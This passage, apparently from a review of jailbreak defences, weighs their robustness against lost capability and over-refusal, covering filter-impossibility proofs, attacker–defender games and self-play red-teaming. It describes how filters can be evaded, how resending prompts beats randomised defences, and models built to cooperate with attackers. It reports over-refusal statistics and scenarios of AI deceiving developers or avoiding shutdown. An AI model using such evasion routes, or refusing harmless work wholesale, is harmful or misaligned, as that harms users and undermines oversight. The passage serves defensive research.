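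In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out how much better retraining could be. Developers usually score a model's answers with a reward, then train the model to increase that reward while penalising any departure from the original model. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. The best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

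Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and a refusal earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. With λ = 0.5, the best retrained model refuses 65% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.47. With λ = 0.25, it refuses 93% of the time, but the divergence rises to 1.27. Even with perfect training, each further gain in safety requires a larger departure from the original model than the one before.

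Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the greatest possible gain in reward is exactly λ times the sum of the KL divergences between the original model and the new one, measured in both directions. They also showed how to estimate this maximum before any training, by sampling answers from the original model. In tests on safety and summarising text, two common training methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the maximum. A simpler method, best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it. With N = 16, the developer has to generate sixteen answers to deliver one.

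The theorem makes no special assumption about the model, but it assumes the reward measures what the developer really wants. If the reward is inaccurate, the model can earn a high score with bad answers, and this gets worse as the developer weakens the penalty. The KL divergence is also only a proxy for lost ability, because a model can change how it answers harmful requests, and so depart from the original, without getting worse at mathematics. Still, the shortfall of PPO and GRPO suggests that part of the capability now lost in safety training is lost because of the training methods, and that developers could reduce this loss.

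### Filters that are weaker than the model

A developer can put a prompt filter in front of the main model without changing the model itself. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this can't work for every model if the filter must run much faster than the model and still let ordinary prompts through. The speed requirement is natural, because a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

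They showed that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. A filter that blocks 90% of these harmful prompts must also block about 90% of the innocent ones. In this setting, any gain in robustness requires an equal increase in over-refusal.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a large, fixed amount of computing time to solve. The model has enough time to recover a puzzle's contents, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues also proved versions of the result for stronger filters and for filters that read the model's answers.

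| Filter | Model and attacker | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts, much faster than the model | A specially built model that can solve the puzzles | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Reads prompts, any practical running time | The model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Reads prompts, any practical running time | The model has a public key that everyone knows | Public-key encryption exists |
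| Reads prompts and answers, may be slower than the model | A malicious model whose harmful answers look safe | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone lock a message that only the holder of a private key can open.

In 2025 all these assumptions were standard in cryptography but unproven. A weakness in one cipher would not refute them. The classic time-lock puzzle, for example, relies on a calculation with the product of two large primes, and anyone who could find the primes, perhaps with a large quantum computer, could solve it quickly. But the theorem requires only that some puzzle has no such shortcut. To refute the assumption about one-way functions, someone would have to show that every function that is easy to compute is also practical to reverse, which would break most of modern cryptography.

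The more important limitation for safeguards in use today is that the theorems concern specially constructed models. They show that filtering fails for some models, but not whether it fails for any model that a company has built. Ball and colleagues admit that their models behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Their example is a seemingly contrived flaw that allowed a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016.

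They conclude that filters can't make a model safe without access to its internal state. The proofs don't cover filters that can read that state, so the limit might not apply to them. If a prompt filter is as powerful as the model, only the result based on time-lock puzzles stops applying. The filter would still fail against a model built to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key, and it would roughly double the computation needed for each request.

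### Equilibria between classifier and attacker

None of these results determines where a race between defenders and attackers would stop. To study this, researchers treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a way of altering inputs.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that no equilibrium exists if both sides make fixed choices and the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering an input. They showed this by following one round of the game.

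1. Because alterations cost something, the attacker changes only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to push across.
2. Inputs of one class therefore leave the strip beside the boundary, and most of those still there belong to the other class. The defender does better by changing the answer for the whole strip.
3. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one, and the attacker changes it.

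Adversarial training against any single attack therefore leaves another attack that works better. The theorem doesn't establish how much better, so the remaining weakness could be small. It also assumes that inputs of either class can turn up anywhere, whereas Yang and colleagues found that classes of images are separated.

The same result shows that an attack designed without knowledge of the classifier is always less effective than one designed for that classifier, once the cost of attacking is included. The theorem concerns small alterations, not jailbreaks, but a universal jailbreak might have a similar disadvantage, comparable to the cost of virulence in the model of plants and fungi.

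Pinot and colleagues showed that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower error under the worst attack. The defender usually uses the original classifier but sometimes switches to one that performs best against the attack on the original. A change to the input that fools one of them tends not to fool the other.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides choose at random and gives a small example. Half the inputs are labelled negative and sit at 0 on a number line. The other half are labelled positive and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1, and the defender has two classifiers. The left classifier answers "positive" only for numbers below −½, and the right one only for numbers above ½.

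Without an attack, each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the inputs. If the defender always uses the same one, the attacker can make it misclassify all of them. If the defender tosses a coin between the two, the attacker has to guess whether to move the negative inputs left or right, and fools the classifier only half the time, so the error falls to 75%. The attacker has to toss a coin as well, because if they always moved the inputs right, the defender could always use the left classifier and cut the error to 50%. When both toss coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

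The equilibrium depends on the defender having only those two classifiers. A third classifier that always answered "negative" would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did. Adding an option can therefore change where a race settles, even if the old equilibrium was stable.

Meunier and colleagues proved that when the attacker and defender can both randomise, the game always has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a chosen amount by changing strategy, however small that amount is. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, or if the set of classifiers meets certain technical conditions. The main assumptions are that losses have an upper limit and that the attacker can move each input only a limited distance. When the classes are far enough apart, a fixed classifier is optimal, so the defender does not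 need to randomise.

All these games count a single attempt on each input. A person attempting a jailbreak can often resend the same prompt until a random choice in the defence lets it through. If a prompt gets past half the time, and each choice is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. A developer could avoid this by making the random choice once per account instead of once per request, but an attacker with several accounts would still get several chances.

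## Experiments on what defences cost the defended model

The theorems can show that some defences must reduce accuracy, but experiments are needed to measure how much a particular defence reduces a particular model's performance. Researchers test the model with and without the defence on harmless inputs, then attack both versions. They have done this longest with image classifiers.

### Image classifiers

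In adversarial training, each training image is altered to fool the current version of an image classifier, which then learns the right answer for the altered image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the resulting models. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, it uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the usual limit of 0.031 on the change to any pixel value. One model from 2019 classified 59.53% of the photographs correctly under these attacks.

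Papers on robust classifiers usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely how accurate a classifier could have been if nobody had tried to make it robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024, with that baseline.

| Test | Robust models | Average accuracy, no attack | Points below the best standard model | Points below a standard model of similar design |
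|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best standard model exaggerates the loss, because that model often has a better network design as well. Comparing similar designs is fairer, but for about half of the models Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related network. Many robust models were also trained on extra images that the standard ones were not, which could hide part of the loss.

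The accuracy gap between robust and standard models has narrowed over the years. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 75.28% under attack. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model and only about two points below that of standard networks of the same family. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, a hybrid of a robust classifier and an ordinary one comes closest to the best standard model, with a gap of 4.3 points.

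Much of the improvement in robustness came from larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results to the formula

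L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the model's loss, a measure of error that here combines performance with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the error that would remain if both were infinite. B and E are larger when the synthetic images are poorer imitations of real photographs.

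Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose better sizes. They matched the previous record with 20% less training compute, then used more compute and 300 million synthetic images to beat it by about three points, reaching 74% accuracy under attack. But the formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 74% model needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

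Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show. For instance, people no longer agreed that one picture of a horse showed a horse, so it is hard to call a classifier wrong for labelling it as something else.

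This complicates the finding by Yang and colleagues that the classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. They measured distances between real photographs. An altered photograph can apparently look to a person as if it belongs to a different class without being close to any real photograph in that class.

For anyone building a classifier, the amount of computation needed becomes a concern long before the 90% ceiling does. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the program has to attack the images first, and the gains from scale are shrinking. However, the estimate of 10³⁰ operations assumes present training methods, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will need better ones.

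A more recent result may point to one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a classifier trained without attacks. The classifier's answers are partly random, so the researchers used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 runs. This different test makes the figure hard to compare with the 75.28% above. The best earlier result for a partly random classifier under the same version of AutoAttack was 71.29%.

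### Eleven defences on six language models

Tests of language models have often not measured whether defences reduce capability. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys and found that 20 used success rate as their only measure of jailbreaks. A defence that always produces safe but useless answers scores very well on that measure.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* avoids this by also measuring how the defences harm the defended model. Zhang and colleagues sorted their eleven defences by how they work. One is a fixed rule, the perplexity filter. Two check the model's answer before the user sees it. Six reword the prompt, add instructions or examples to it, or have the model consider the request before answering. Two, including SmoothLLM, disturb the prompt's text to try to break an attack.

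The researchers measured safety with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains harmless prompts with alarming words. They measured over-refusal on those harmless prompts and on 1,000 everyday requests. They also measured accuracy on questions in mathematics, health and law, and on tests of following instructions. Another AI model sorted the answers into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand.

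The defences fail in different ways on Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The refusal figures below count only full refusals, and the mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of school problems.

| Defence on Mistral-7B | Unsafe prompts answered | School mathematics correct | Alarming but harmless prompts refused | Everyday requests refused | Delay compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
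| None | 28% | 55% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.0× |
| Self-Defend | 1% | 1% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1.1× |
| Intention analysis | 14% | 1% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.8× |
| PriorityGoal | 11% | 48% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.8× |
| LlamaGuard | 26% | 55% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.0× |
| Perplexity filter | 28% | 55% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 1.1× |
| SmoothLLM | 28% | 44% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 6.1× |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31% | 32% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5× |

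Self-Defend, which has the model consider whether a request is harmful before answering it, cut the share of unsafe prompts that Mistral answered from 28% to 1% (first column), but most of that gain comes from refusing nearly everything. Mistral fully refused almost none of the harmless XSTest prompts without the defence and four fifths of them with it. Refusing four fifths of all requests at random would have cut the share of unsafe prompts answered to about 5%. Self-Defend did better than that, so it does tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent, but almost no product could tolerate refusing so many harmless requests.

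The collapse in mathematics may partly reflect the same tendency to refuse, since an accuracy test gives no credit for a refusal. With intention analysis, however, Mistral refused few requests outright but still got only 1% of the mathematics right, so a developer who tracked only the refusal rate would have missed the loss.

The same defence can do far less damage to another model. With Self-Defend, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.5% of unsafe prompts instead of 7.5%, and fully refused 17% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 5%. Its score in school mathematics stayed at 81%, but its accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks answers, did not change Llama's or Mistral's score in school mathematics, but it cut Llama's accuracy on law questions from 31% to 9%.

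Unlike Self-Defend, the perplexity filter preserved accuracy but refused many everyday requests. It also did very little for safety, reducing the share of unsafe prompts that got an answer by one percentage point or less on five of the six models. The filter refused everyday requests more often than the alarming-sounding ones in XSTest, perhaps because real users write less tidily than the people who compose test prompts. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe over-refusal as consistently worse on XSTest.

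Some defences reduced the model's capability and also made it less safe. In 22 of the 65 combinations of defence and model in the safety test, the defended model answered more unsafe prompts than the undefended one. Some of these differences were only one or two prompts, but others were large. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, gave the best result of all on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But on Llama it raised the share of unsafe prompts answered from 7.5% to 26% and cut the school mathematics score from 81% to 8%.

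These results don't show how well any of the defences stop jailbreaks. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are plain requests, with no attempt to get past a safeguard, so the perplexity filter, for example, has no improbable text to catch. Zhang and colleagues recommend SmoothLLM for its strength against certain jailbreaks, but their test could not have shown that strength. The models were also small and open, and all the tests were in English.

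### The same kinds of defence under attack

Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences against plain harmful prompts and attacks. They put two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B, inside a simple agent that could use tools. They ran nine published attacks on Llama, each with 50 harmful instructions.

Without a defence, Llama answered 2.5% of the plain harmful prompts in XSTest. But the nine attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, and the strongest succeeded 76% of the time.

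| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Average attack success | Success of the strongest attack | Harmless prompts refused | Usefulness score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 76% | 8% | 76% | 14 s |
| SafeProbing | 5% | 18% | 6% | 75% | 16 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6% | 20% | 22% | 75% | 15 s |
| Aligner | 4% | 8% | 16% | 45% | 93 s |
| Paraphrase | 1% | 2% | 33% | 47% | 41 s |
| JBShield | 4% | 20% | 88% | 32% | 11 s |
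| SmoothLLM | 20% | 60% | 10% | 67% | 59 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 14 s |

Refusals here include partial ones. The usefulness score is an AI judge's rating of the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to harmless XSTest prompts. Prompt Guard, as set up in this test, stopped every attack because it refused everything, like the constant classifier in the earlier theorem.

A defence can work well against attacks but poorly on plain harmful prompts. With Aligner, a separate model that revises unsafe answers, Llama answered 24% of plain harmful prompts, almost ten times as many as with no defence. But Aligner cut the average success rate of attacks from 34% to 4%. Rewording the prompt was among the least effective methods in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but among the most effective in tests by Mia and colleagues. Rewording can preserve the meaning of a plain harmful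 request while removing the specific phrasing that a jailbreak depends on.

Defences that let through fewer attacks tended to refuse more harmless prompts, but the link was too weak to suggest that robustness always requires over-refusal. Across the 16 defences, the rank correlation between attack success and over-refusal is about −0.4, which could be chance in a sample that small. Some defences did poorly on both measures. Erase-and-Check, which removes pieces of the prompt and checks what is left, refused 47% of harmless prompts and still let through 21% of attacks.

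SafeProbing is the clearest evidence that a defence can greatly improve safety with only small drawbacks. It looks for signs, while the model is writing, that the model itself classifies the answer as unsafe. On Llama, it stopped most of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded, with slightly fewer refusals and a delay of about two seconds. The drawbacks were larger on Qwen, where refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.4% to 7.6% and the response time nearly doubled. The 5% average attack success rate also understates the risk from a determined attacker, who could try all nine attacks and settle on the strongest, which still worked 18% of the time.

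Qwen3.5-4B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded that the leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable to attack as other models. SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how the model chooses each word, cut Qwen's reasoning from about 1,020 tokens (pieces of words) per request to 11. Qwen's usefulness score fell from 76% to 57%, and it was no safer on plain harmful prompts. Because it skipped the reasoning, it answered in less than half the time, so a comparison of computing time alone would make SafeDecoding look like an improvement.

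Delays measured on short questions can also understate the delay on longer tasks. Self-Eval, in which the model judges its own output, added less than a second to Llama's responses on XSTest. When Mia and colleagues attacked Llama on longer agent tasks, Self-Eval raised the average time from 122 to 503 seconds under one attack and from 33 to 104 seconds under another. It blocked every harmful final answer in those tests. But under the first attack, 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe, which matters if the agent acts on a plan before anyone checks its answer.

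Mia and colleagues also combined safety, usefulness and efficiency into one score, and the undefended model came in the top three for both Llama and Qwen. This is weak evidence for doing without defences, because the safety part of the score used plain harmful prompts, nearly all of which both models already refused, so a defence could improve it only slightly. The undefended Llama would have scored much lower if the score had been based on the nine attacks.

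### Making safety training cheaper

Most of the defences above leave the model unchanged and add computation to each request. Of the 20 defences that Xu and colleagues list, 13 work this way, and three of those run a model several times for a single prompt. The other seven retrain the model. This happens only once, but it affects everything the model does and can weaken harmless abilities. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax.

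Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, argue that part of the loss is a kind of forgetting. Each step of training moves the model's parameters in the direction that most quickly improves safety, known as the gradient. Some of that movement may undo what the model learned earlier. Their method tries to remove the harmful part of each step:

1. Every few steps, compute the gradients for small sets of ordinary material, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. These are the directions in which a change would most affect those abilities.
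2. Compute the safety gradient, g, as usual.
3. Subtract the part of g that lies along the ordinary directions, and move the parameters only along what is left.

The new step is g − U(Uᵀg), where g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the ordinary gradients. For example, if a model has only two parameters, the ordinary direction is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the method removes the 3 and keeps (0, 4). For a small step, helpfulness stays the same and safety improves by 16 units instead of 25, so about a third of the immediate gain is lost. If the two gradients pointed the same way, the new step would be zero and the model would not learn from the safety gradient.

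Real models have billions of parameters and far more room to avoid such conflicts. Sun and colleagues applied the method to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during standard two-stage safety training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Standard training | With the method | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Standard training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongReject) | 45 | 96 | 97 | 57 | 100 | 94 |
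| Safety (WildChat) | 16 | 66 | 64 | 16 | 59 | 46 |
| Following instructions | 64 | 52 | 64 | 67 | 43 | 58 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 69 | 70 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

On Qwen, the method restored nearly all of the lost ability to follow instructions with almost no loss of safety, though general knowledge declined slightly further. On Llama, it restored more than half of the lost ability, but safety scores were 5 and 14 points lower than after standard training. The Llama result is closer to trading some safety for usefulness than to avoiding the trade-off.

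Sun and colleagues' headline figure, the average percentage change over ten tests, makes their method look better. By that measure, it raises the overall gain from 34% to 43% on Qwen and from 20% to 33% on Llama. The short factual questions account for most of the difference on Qwen and more than all of it on Llama. Llama's score on them rose from 0.3% to 3.3%, but because the original model scored only 1.9%, those three points count as a change of about 158%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual tests.

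An older remedy is to mix ordinary examples into the safety training. In the same comparison, it restored Qwen's factual score but left its StrongReject score at 73 instead of 96. It also used more computing. One stage of training took 1 hour 49 minutes with the standard method, 4 hours 5 minutes with ordinary examples mixed in, and 2 hours 56 minutes with the new method.

Another approach starts much earlier, in pretraining, when a language model learns most of what it knows from vast amounts of text. That text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether different stories would produce a better-behaved model. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one of them, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up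 about 1% of the text.

They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. Before any safety training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions about topics the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same safety training, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

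The model with the added documents averaged 45% on seven tests of ability, compared with 49% for the ordinary one. Adding the documents only in the last tenth or the last hundredth of pretraining reduced the loss to two points and kept most of the benefit. The loss was uneven. In the model trained on the documents throughout, the score on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so they can't tell how much of a difference of a few points is due to chance.

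The scenarios concern what an AI system does of its own accord, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model could behave very well in them and still be easy to jailbreak. So the experiment shows that developers can substantially change a model's behaviour with little loss of capability, but it's only indirect evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is made robust to jailbreaks.

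### Whether the savings survive an adaptive attack

The capability a model loses to a defence has to be weighed against the robustness it gains, which may shrink once attackers design an attack for that defence. A method that cuts attack success from 34% to 5% in a fixed test with little loss of capability is worthwhile. But if an adaptive attack brought the rate back to 30%, the method would provide almost no protection.

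Sun and colleagues made one such check, using an automated attack that searches for a jailbreak against each version of Qwen separately. It succeeded 82% of the time on the original model. One type of safety training reduced that to 32%, or 26% with their method, and another reduced it to 54%, or 24% with their method. At least against this attack, their method made the defence no weaker and may have made it stronger. But the attack was a general one, not designed to defeat their method, and it still worked about a quarter of the time. They did not try the attack on the two-stage training that produced their best results, and they say wider tests with adaptive attacks and longer conversations are still needed.

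There is even less evidence about SafeProbing, because the nine attacks came from earlier research and were not built to defeat it. Mia and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker may get past defences that read a model's internal signals, since a fixed detector is a fixed target. SafeProbing's small effect on capability may be due to its reliance on a signal that the model already produces, and an attacker who could suppress that signal would leave the defence with nothing to detect.

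To show that one defence really degrades a model less than another, a study would have to let attackers examine both defences, give them the same time and budget against each, and then compare how well the model still serves honest users when attacks succeed equally often. None of these studies of language models did that.

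## Experiments in which attackers and defenders both adapt

To see how an arms race develops, researchers have to let attackers and defenders adapt to each other. They usually do this through self-play, in which one AI model writes attacks, another tries to resist them, and both learn from the results. The term comes from game-playing programs that improve by playing against themselves.

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but it loses to certain unusual strategies. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to fix this. One was to repeatedly train an attacker and then retrain KataGo against it. The retrained program could beat the attackers it had trained against, but new attackers still defeated it, mostly with variations on the same kind of strategy. Go should be easier to defend than a language model, because its rules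 never change and anyone can tell who has won, whereas someone has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful.

### How self-play safety training works

Self-play uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A typical round of jailbreak training has five steps:

1. The training program picks a request, which may be harmful or harmless.
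2. The attacker rewrites it. If the request is harmful, the attacker tries to get it past the defender. If it is harmless, the attacker tries to make it look suspicious.
3. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A judge, usually a third AI model, decides whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
5. The attacker scores points for harmful answers and for refusals of harmless requests. The defender scores points for avoiding both, and training adjusts the two models accordingly.

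Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing, so the scoring penalises over-refusal. If the defender loses one point for refusing a harmless request and ten for giving a harmful answer, it will usually refuse when unsure.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run self-play at by far the largest scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of one of its main models. The paper calls this the largest documented safety training run.

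GPT-Red mostly practises prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking. In the most common kind of prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent working for a user reads and follows them. A robust agent ignores the planted instructions and finishes the user's task, so robustness and usefulness largely go together. In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer, so the model can be safe only by withholding something the user asked for. Therefore, even if a defence against prompt injection reduces capability only slightly, that is weak evidence that a defence against jailbreaks would do the same.

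In a controlled experiment with a small defender, the attacker's success rate rose when the attacker found a new approach, fell as the defender learned to resist, and then rose again. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness on tests kept out of training rose almost steadily. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that trained against a fixed one.

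A success rate that rises and falls could be a sign of either escalation or cycling. Biologists distinguish the two by testing phages from one date against bacteria from another, and Wallace and colleagues did much the same with saved copies of their models. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at beating almost every version of the defender, including old versions. The contest therefore escalated, at least over this run. If it had been cycling, attackers should have lost the ability to beat defenders from several rounds before.

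Attackers that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack, so that it had to find each one's particular weaknesses. In a test of an early version against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others.

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of a new model, GPT-5.6. For one test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held whole collections of tasks out of training, including all those in which agents write software. GPT-5.6 withstood between about 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The researchers also had GPT-Red attack each model since GPT-5.3. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every new model, to below 4% against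 GPT-5.6.

That last figure may make GPT-5.6 look safer than it is. GPT-Red could try attacks on GPT-5.6 during the exercise, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The experience with Go suggests that an attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 would do better. OpenAI plans to train such attackers, and expects each more robust model to produce a stronger attacker, which will help make the next model more robust. Wallace and colleagues report no levelling off and consider robustness far from solved.

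These experiments give much less information about how much the defences reduce capability. Their evaluations include over-refusal, but their main results are all about robustness. GPT-5.6 also learned many ordinary skills during the same training, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 could not isolate the loss caused by the defence. That would require a second GPT-5.6, trained in the same way but without the attacks.

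### Three versions of the game on smaller models

Academic and industrial researchers have run self-play on small open models and measured the loss of capability in more detail. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The game is close to zero-sum, so one side's gain is roughly the other's loss.

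Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, and to making the game zero-sum. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models and rewards the attacker only for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. An AI judge picks the better of two answers, because AI judges are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them.

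*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the attacker and defender as separate models, but trains them in turns, freezing one while the other learns. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so it first trains the attacker on examples.

All three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows each model before and after training. The lookalikes are harmless requests worded to resemble jailbreaks. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over a stronger reference model's answers to the same ordinary requests.

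| Method and model | Jailbreak prompts that worked | Harmless lookalikes answered | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen | 86% → 49% | 99% → 98% | 33% → 35% |
| AdvGame, Qwen | 70% → 9% | 100% → 94% | 30% → 28% |
| MAGIC, Qwen | 70% → 20% | 99% → 97% | 34% → 33% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama | 68% → 21% | 98% → 94% | 25% → 21% |
| AdvGame, Llama | 59% → 6% | 99% → 70% | 30% → 33% |
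| MAGIC, Llama | 66% → 15% | 99% → 97% | 24% → 24% |

The rows are hard to compare. In one team's test, 86% of jailbreak prompts worked on the untrained Qwen model, compared with about 70% in the other two tests, probably because the teams used different judges. The changes within each row are more informative. On Qwen, large gains in robustness came with small losses elsewhere. On Llama, AdvGame left the fewest working jailbreaks, but the model also stopped answering nearly a third of the harmless lookalikes. Its answers to ordinary requests improved, so a test of general quality would not have detected this loss.

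Larger models did not always lose less capability. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many parameters, the share of jailbreak prompts that worked fell from 58% to 8%. But the share of its ordinary answers that the judge preferred fell from 38% to 31%, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 38% to 34%.

Liu and colleagues came closest to showing a direct trade-off between robustness and usefulness. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play alone reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that worked from 74% to 27%, but it also reduced the rate at which the model's ordinary answers were preferred from 37% to 21%. Mixing ordinary examples into the training restored that rate to 38%, but 37% of jailbreak prompts then worked.

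Another of their variants makes this trade-off look less inevitable. When they did not require the models to write out their reasoning, 31% of jailbreak prompts worked and preference stayed at 38%, nearly the best result on both measures. Under the same variant, though, Llama resisted almost every jailbreak prompt but answered only 53% of harmless lookalikes. The size of the loss, and where it appeared, depended on training details with no obvious connection to safety.

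Self-play takes longer than training on a fixed set of attacks (44 to 48% longer for Self-RedTeam without the ordinary examples). All three teams compared the two approaches and found some benefit from letting the attacker adapt, though the benefit differed. With AdvGame on Qwen, letting the attacker learn cut the share of working jailbreak prompts from 17% to 9% and hardly changed the model's usefulness. With MAGIC on Qwen, it made the defender somewhat less robust, with 20% of jailbreak prompts working instead of 13%. But the defender answered 95% of the alarming but harmless prompts in XSTest instead of 81%, and its answers to ordinary prompts were preferred 33% of the time instead of 23%. An attacker that keeps inventing harmless requests that look harmful may teach the defender not to refuse for superficial reasons.

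Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This agrees with OpenAI's experience that an attacker needs varied or changing opponents to keep producing new kinds of attack.

Training can reach an equilibrium between attacker and defender and still leave the model vulnerable to other attacks. Wen and colleagues report that their game gradually stabilised, as the attacker found it harder to discover anything that worked. But when they tested published automated attacks on the finished Qwen model, the most effective one still succeeded 55% of the time, down from 75%. The most effective of the published attacks on AdvGame's Qwen model succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. Against Self-RedTeam's version, attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded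 80% of the time, down from 88%.

### Why a safe equilibrium may be useless

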